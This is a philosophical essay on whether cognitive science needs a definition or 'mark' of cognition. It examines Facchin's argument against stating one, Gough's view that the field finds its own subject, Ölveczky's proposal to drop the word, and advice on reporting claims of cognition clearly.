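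A scientific definition of life may be possible, but Machery thinks it would be pointless because each discipline needs a different one. Researchers who study the origin of life want a permissive definition that covers its simplest forms. Those who try to create life in computer programs should want a demanding one, because meeting an easy standard would not be impressive. There would then be several definitions, with no reason to say that one of them states what life really is.

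This part of the comparison fits cognition well. According to Facchin, representatives of microbiology and plant science favour permissive definitions that cover the organisms they study. Roboticists know that very simple machines can navigate their surroundings skilfully, so they favour definitions that only more sophisticated robots meet.

Biologists can search for life on other planets without a definition of life, as long as they have a test that would detect some kinds of it. NASA's exobiology programme has adopted a definition, on which life is a self-sustained chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. But a short mission can't wait to see whether anything evolves, and the Viking mission of 1976 looked for signs of microbial metabolism on Mars instead. An experimenter looking for learning in a pea plant can likewise use a test that detects some kinds of learning without first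 defining it.

Akagi agrees that biologists can manage without a definition of life, but says that definitions of cognition are used differently. Biologists would study viruses even if a definition said that viruses are not alive, whereas philosophers use definitions of cognition to argue that certain research is misguided. Adams and Aizawa's conditions, for example, are meant to show that cognitive scientists should not spend their effort on processes that extend beyond the head.

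Gough describes a case that supports Akagi's point. Randall Beer modelled some behaviours of whole organisms without using representations, and found that cognitive scientists often dismissed the work as irrelevant because they thought the behaviours were too simple and too unlike real cognition. Beer introduced the phrase "minimally cognitive behavior" to mean the simplest behaviour that deserves a cognitive scientist's attention. Opinions about what is cognitive evidently affect which research people take seriously. But it doesn't follow that an agreed definition would have helped, since a demanding one would have excluded Beer's work more firmly.

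### Letting the science find its own subject

Gough thinks cognitive scientists should discover what their field covers as they go along, and that a definition should follow their work instead of directing it. William Ramsey takes the opposite view, that scientists normally start from the things they want to explain. His example is geology, which explains mountains, rocks and minerals.

Gough answers that even geology has changed what it studies. On one popular account, the Moon's craters became part of geology when geologists found that they could study layers on the Moon as they did on Earth. Physicists once thought they were studying matter that moves by contact, and physics matured partly by giving up this idea. Cognitive scientists now study consciousness, which few of them discussed when the field began. A fixed definition of the subject would have hindered each of these changes.

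Gough also points out that economists and molecular biologists study memory and planning. A list of topics therefore can't distinguish cognitive science from other fields, though the way cognitive scientists approach those topics may.

On this view, a slightly vague definition can still be useful. Allen suggests "adaptive information processing" as a working definition for newcomers. It has exceptions, such as the systematic errors in human judgment, and people disagree about what "adaptive" and "information" mean, but it gives a student some idea of what to expect. Gough adds that a vague definition lets people in different disciplines see themselves as studying the same thing, which gives them a reason to talk to each other. A definition so vague that it covers almost everything no longer does this.

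Gough would rather have philosophers give practical advice directly. In 2010 Adams and Aizawa warned that if cognitive scientists studied brains and tools together, their subject might become so broad that the field would fall apart. People can assess that warning by looking at how such research turns out, which is harder to do when the warning is framed as a claim about what cognition essentially is.

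A difficulty for Gough is that someone has to say which science is supposed to find its own subject. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini denies that cognitive science is a single science. In a blog post, he observes that 47 years after a 1978 Sloan Foundation report tried to establish the field, it has some programmes, journals and conferences but almost no departments. The report's list of disciplines also left out psychiatry and behavioural biology. Piccinini prefers the term "mind sciences", though one reader replied that "mind" is even less clear than "cognition".

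Gough could answer that researchers can start from clear examples, such as human memory, and work outwards by looking for important similarities, whatever they call the field. This seems right, but bacteria resemble people in some ways and not in others. Researchers will therefore partly choose the field's subject, according to their interests, rather than simply discover it.

### Facchin's argument

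In 2023 Facchin argued that nobody can state a mark of the cognitive, at least for now. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A mark would have to capture either the everyday idea of cognition or a scientific one.
2. People's intuitions about cognition vary, and everyday concepts do not seem to contain necessary conditions, so a mark probably can't capture the everyday idea.
3. Even if it could, it would not help scientists, because intuitions are a poor guide to scientific kinds.
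4. A scientific mark would have to come from cognitive science, but the field's research traditions imply marks that contradict each other.
5. These traditions all seem worth pursuing, and neither evidence nor argument can show which of their marks is right.
6. So nobody can state a mark unless cognitive science changes.

The third step is well supported. Jade is two different minerals, though people long thought it was one kind of stone. Akagi gives the example of Francis Bacon, who thought that a scientific theory of heat had to identify what fire, sunshine and warm baths have in common with wine and wool.

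For the fourth step, Facchin contrasts some followers of Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor, who think cognition is in an important sense independent of a person's surroundings, with enactivists, who think it essentially depends on them. Defining cognition as whatever fits either description, and adding more descriptions until every tradition was satisfied, would leave cognitive science as it is. It would answer none of the three questions about what to study, how to study it and who should take part.

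The dispute over representation illustrates the fifth step. Both sides accept that animals have internal states that track things in the world and affect behaviour. They disagree about whether this makes the states representations, so examining the brain more closely may not settle the matter. Arguments have also eliminated few traditions. Behaviourism survived Chomsky's criticisms, and research on neural networks survived Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 analysis of their limits.

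Facchin allows that cognition may have a mark, since one tradition might eventually prevail or several might merge. But anyone content to wait for that must expect cognitive science to develop well without a mark, and so has little reason to look for one now.

### Do surveys show that intuitions vary?

Facchin's evidence about everyday intuitions is thin. One source is a 2005 report on a survey of 2,000 people about robots. According to Facchin, 44% of Swiss people thought robots are genuinely intelligent and 56% thought they are not. Another is a 2017 study in which Italian high-school students attributed mental properties, including the ability to plan, to androids much more readily than Japanese students did.

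Neither result is directly about cognition. A person might call a robot intelligent because it does difficult things, without having any view on whether it has cognition. The results also may not show that people have different concepts of intelligence. Two people might agree that intelligence is the ability to solve new problems but disagree about whether robots can do that. The opinions are also old, and people who have since used much more capable machines might answer differently.

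A better survey would describe in detail how several systems work, to give respondents the same facts, and then ask which of them have cognition. Many people might not know what to say, because "cognition" is hardly an everyday word. Allen calls it philosophical and scientific jargon, and thinks "memory" and "problem solving" are closer to ordinary English. Facchin also cites the eleven answers in Bayne and colleagues to show that educated people define cognition differently, but those contributors were explaining a term from their own work.

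These problems weaken the second step, but they don't justify the search for a mark of cognition that fits the everyday idea of it. If most people have no settled idea of cognition, there is nothing for such a mark to fit.

### Theories and definitions

The most questionable assumption in Facchin's argument is that each tradition's theory of cognition implies a definition of the word. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought the Sun shone because it was slowly contracting. Later physicists found that it shines because of nuclear fusion. These theories contradict each other, but nobody had to redefine "the Sun". Similarly, "cognition is computation" may be a theory about how people remember and perceive, not a statement of what makes those processes cognitive.

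Facchin also says that the traditions compete because they all try to explain cognitive processes. To compete, they must mean roughly the same thing by "cognition", because if enactivists and their opponents meant quite different things, both could be right. So if they do compete, they share some idea of cognition that doesn't come from either theory.

Facchin could answer that they share only some clear examples, such as remembering, which do not settle whether a bacterium is cognitive. That seems a good answer, and it preserves the conclusion that nobody can yet state a mark of the cognitive. But it implies that the obstacle is disagreement about difficult cases more than contradiction between theories. Corcoran and colleagues use the same theory as Sims and Kiverstein but draw the boundary in a different place, which fits this explanation well.

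Evidence also matters more than the fifth step implies. Minsky and Papert's analysis did not end research on neural networks, but the later success of larger networks, including language models, gave researchers a strong reason to work on them. That success helped to answer the question of which traditions are worth pursuing, one of the questions for which people wanted a definition, even though it didn't show that cognition is by definition what networks do.

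Facchin also argues, without relying on the disputed steps, that anyone who looks for a mark assumes every process is either definitely cognitive or definitely not. Facchin knows of no good argument for this assumption. If some processes in slime moulds are borderline cases, a precise definition that classified each of them as cognitive or not cognitive would be wrong.

### Should neuroscientists stop using the word?

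In Bayne and colleagues, the neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky suggests that his field seriously consider giving up the word "cognition". He imagines a scale of mental processes, from the simple reflex of whisking away a fly to a decisive chess move, which requires complex processing, memory and learned models of the world. He doesn't mind calling this scale cognition, but the word also implies a separate category with a clear boundary, and he sees none.

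For about a month, Ölveczky asked colleagues who favoured the term "cognition" to define it. Their answers included claims that it requires learning, that it isn't a reflex, that it depends on activity generated within the brain, that it needs stored models, and that it relies on spatial maps. He doesn't report how many people he asked or how common each answer was, so the poll shows only that neuroscientists' answers vary.

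The answers also conflict less than they seem to. A chess move would probably count as cognition under most of them. They differ on cases like typing a familiar password, which is learned and is not a reflex but may need no model or map.

Ölveczky's main argument is that neural circuits carry out algorithms, not "cognition". Researchers have to describe those algorithms exactly, and a vague word can make them think they have explained more than they have. If Heyes is right that the word adds little to the science anyway, most explanations would lose nothing without it.

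Allen reports a finding that shows how this might work. Thomas Hills and colleagues had people search for resources in a spatial task and then search their memories in an unrelated one. How long people persisted in the memory task depended on how patchily the resources had been distributed in the spatial task. The word "search" describes what the two tasks have in common more informatively than "cognition" does.

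Still, dropping the word would have drawbacks. A doctor who tells a family that a patient has "cognitive impairment" conveys that the problem is with abilities such as memory or attention, not with walking. Someone who studies how animals look for food and someone who studies human memory might also never have compared their results if they had not both thought of their subject as cognition. Ölveczky acknowledges that neuroscientists use the word to frame their research and generalise their findings, and that replacing it would not be easy.

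A new general term would probably become vague too, as people applied it to new cases. A more modest reform would be to keep "cognition" in the names of fields and journals but avoid it in explanations, since a statement like "the bird solved the problem by cognition" explains little anyway.

### When does vagueness cause errors?

The vagueness of "cognition" is harmless when nobody draws a conclusion from the word. A psychologist can work in a department of cognitive science without knowing exactly what the name covers. A medical paper that mentions "cognitive decline" and gives the scores on each test is unlikely to mislead anyone who reads the scores.

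Researchers can make errors when they combine different measurements under one name. Suppose a drug improves people's reaction times by 0.4 standard deviations but worsens their recall of word lists by the same amount. If a researcher averages the two results and calls the average "cognition", the effect is (0.4 − 0.4) / 2 = 0. Reporting that the drug "does not affect cognition" would then hide the decline in recall, which matters to someone who already has trouble remembering appointments.

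Readers can also misunderstand a claim when the author uses "cognition" in the broad sense and they take it in the narrow one. Heyes suspects that this happened with the rooks, and Chittka has a similar worry about claims of cognition in plants. Denials can mislead readers too, because "plants have no cognition" could mean that experimenters looked for learning and found none, or only that the author's definition excludes anything without a brain.

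In Bayne and colleagues, Heyes recommends that authors say whether they are using the liberal or the conservative sense. Those who use the conservative sense should also state what the animal supposedly knows or understands, and why reasoning explains its behaviour better than some other process. For the rooks, they might claim that the birds know a sinking stone raises the water, and would then have to rule out learning from past rewards.

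Authors who write about people, plants or machines could follow similar advice:

- Say whether "cognition" includes perception and emotion, if this affects the claim.
- Name the ability that was tested and the result, so that readers don't have to infer them from the word.
- If the claim is that something has or lacks cognition, state the criterion and mention that others use different ones.

For example, a reader told that "slime moulds have cognition" has to guess what the moulds did. An author could instead write that slime moulds crossed quinine faster after several days of practice but still avoided caffeine, and add that this counts as cognition if the word covers all learning. A reader who thinks that cognition requires concepts could then accept the finding and reject only the label.
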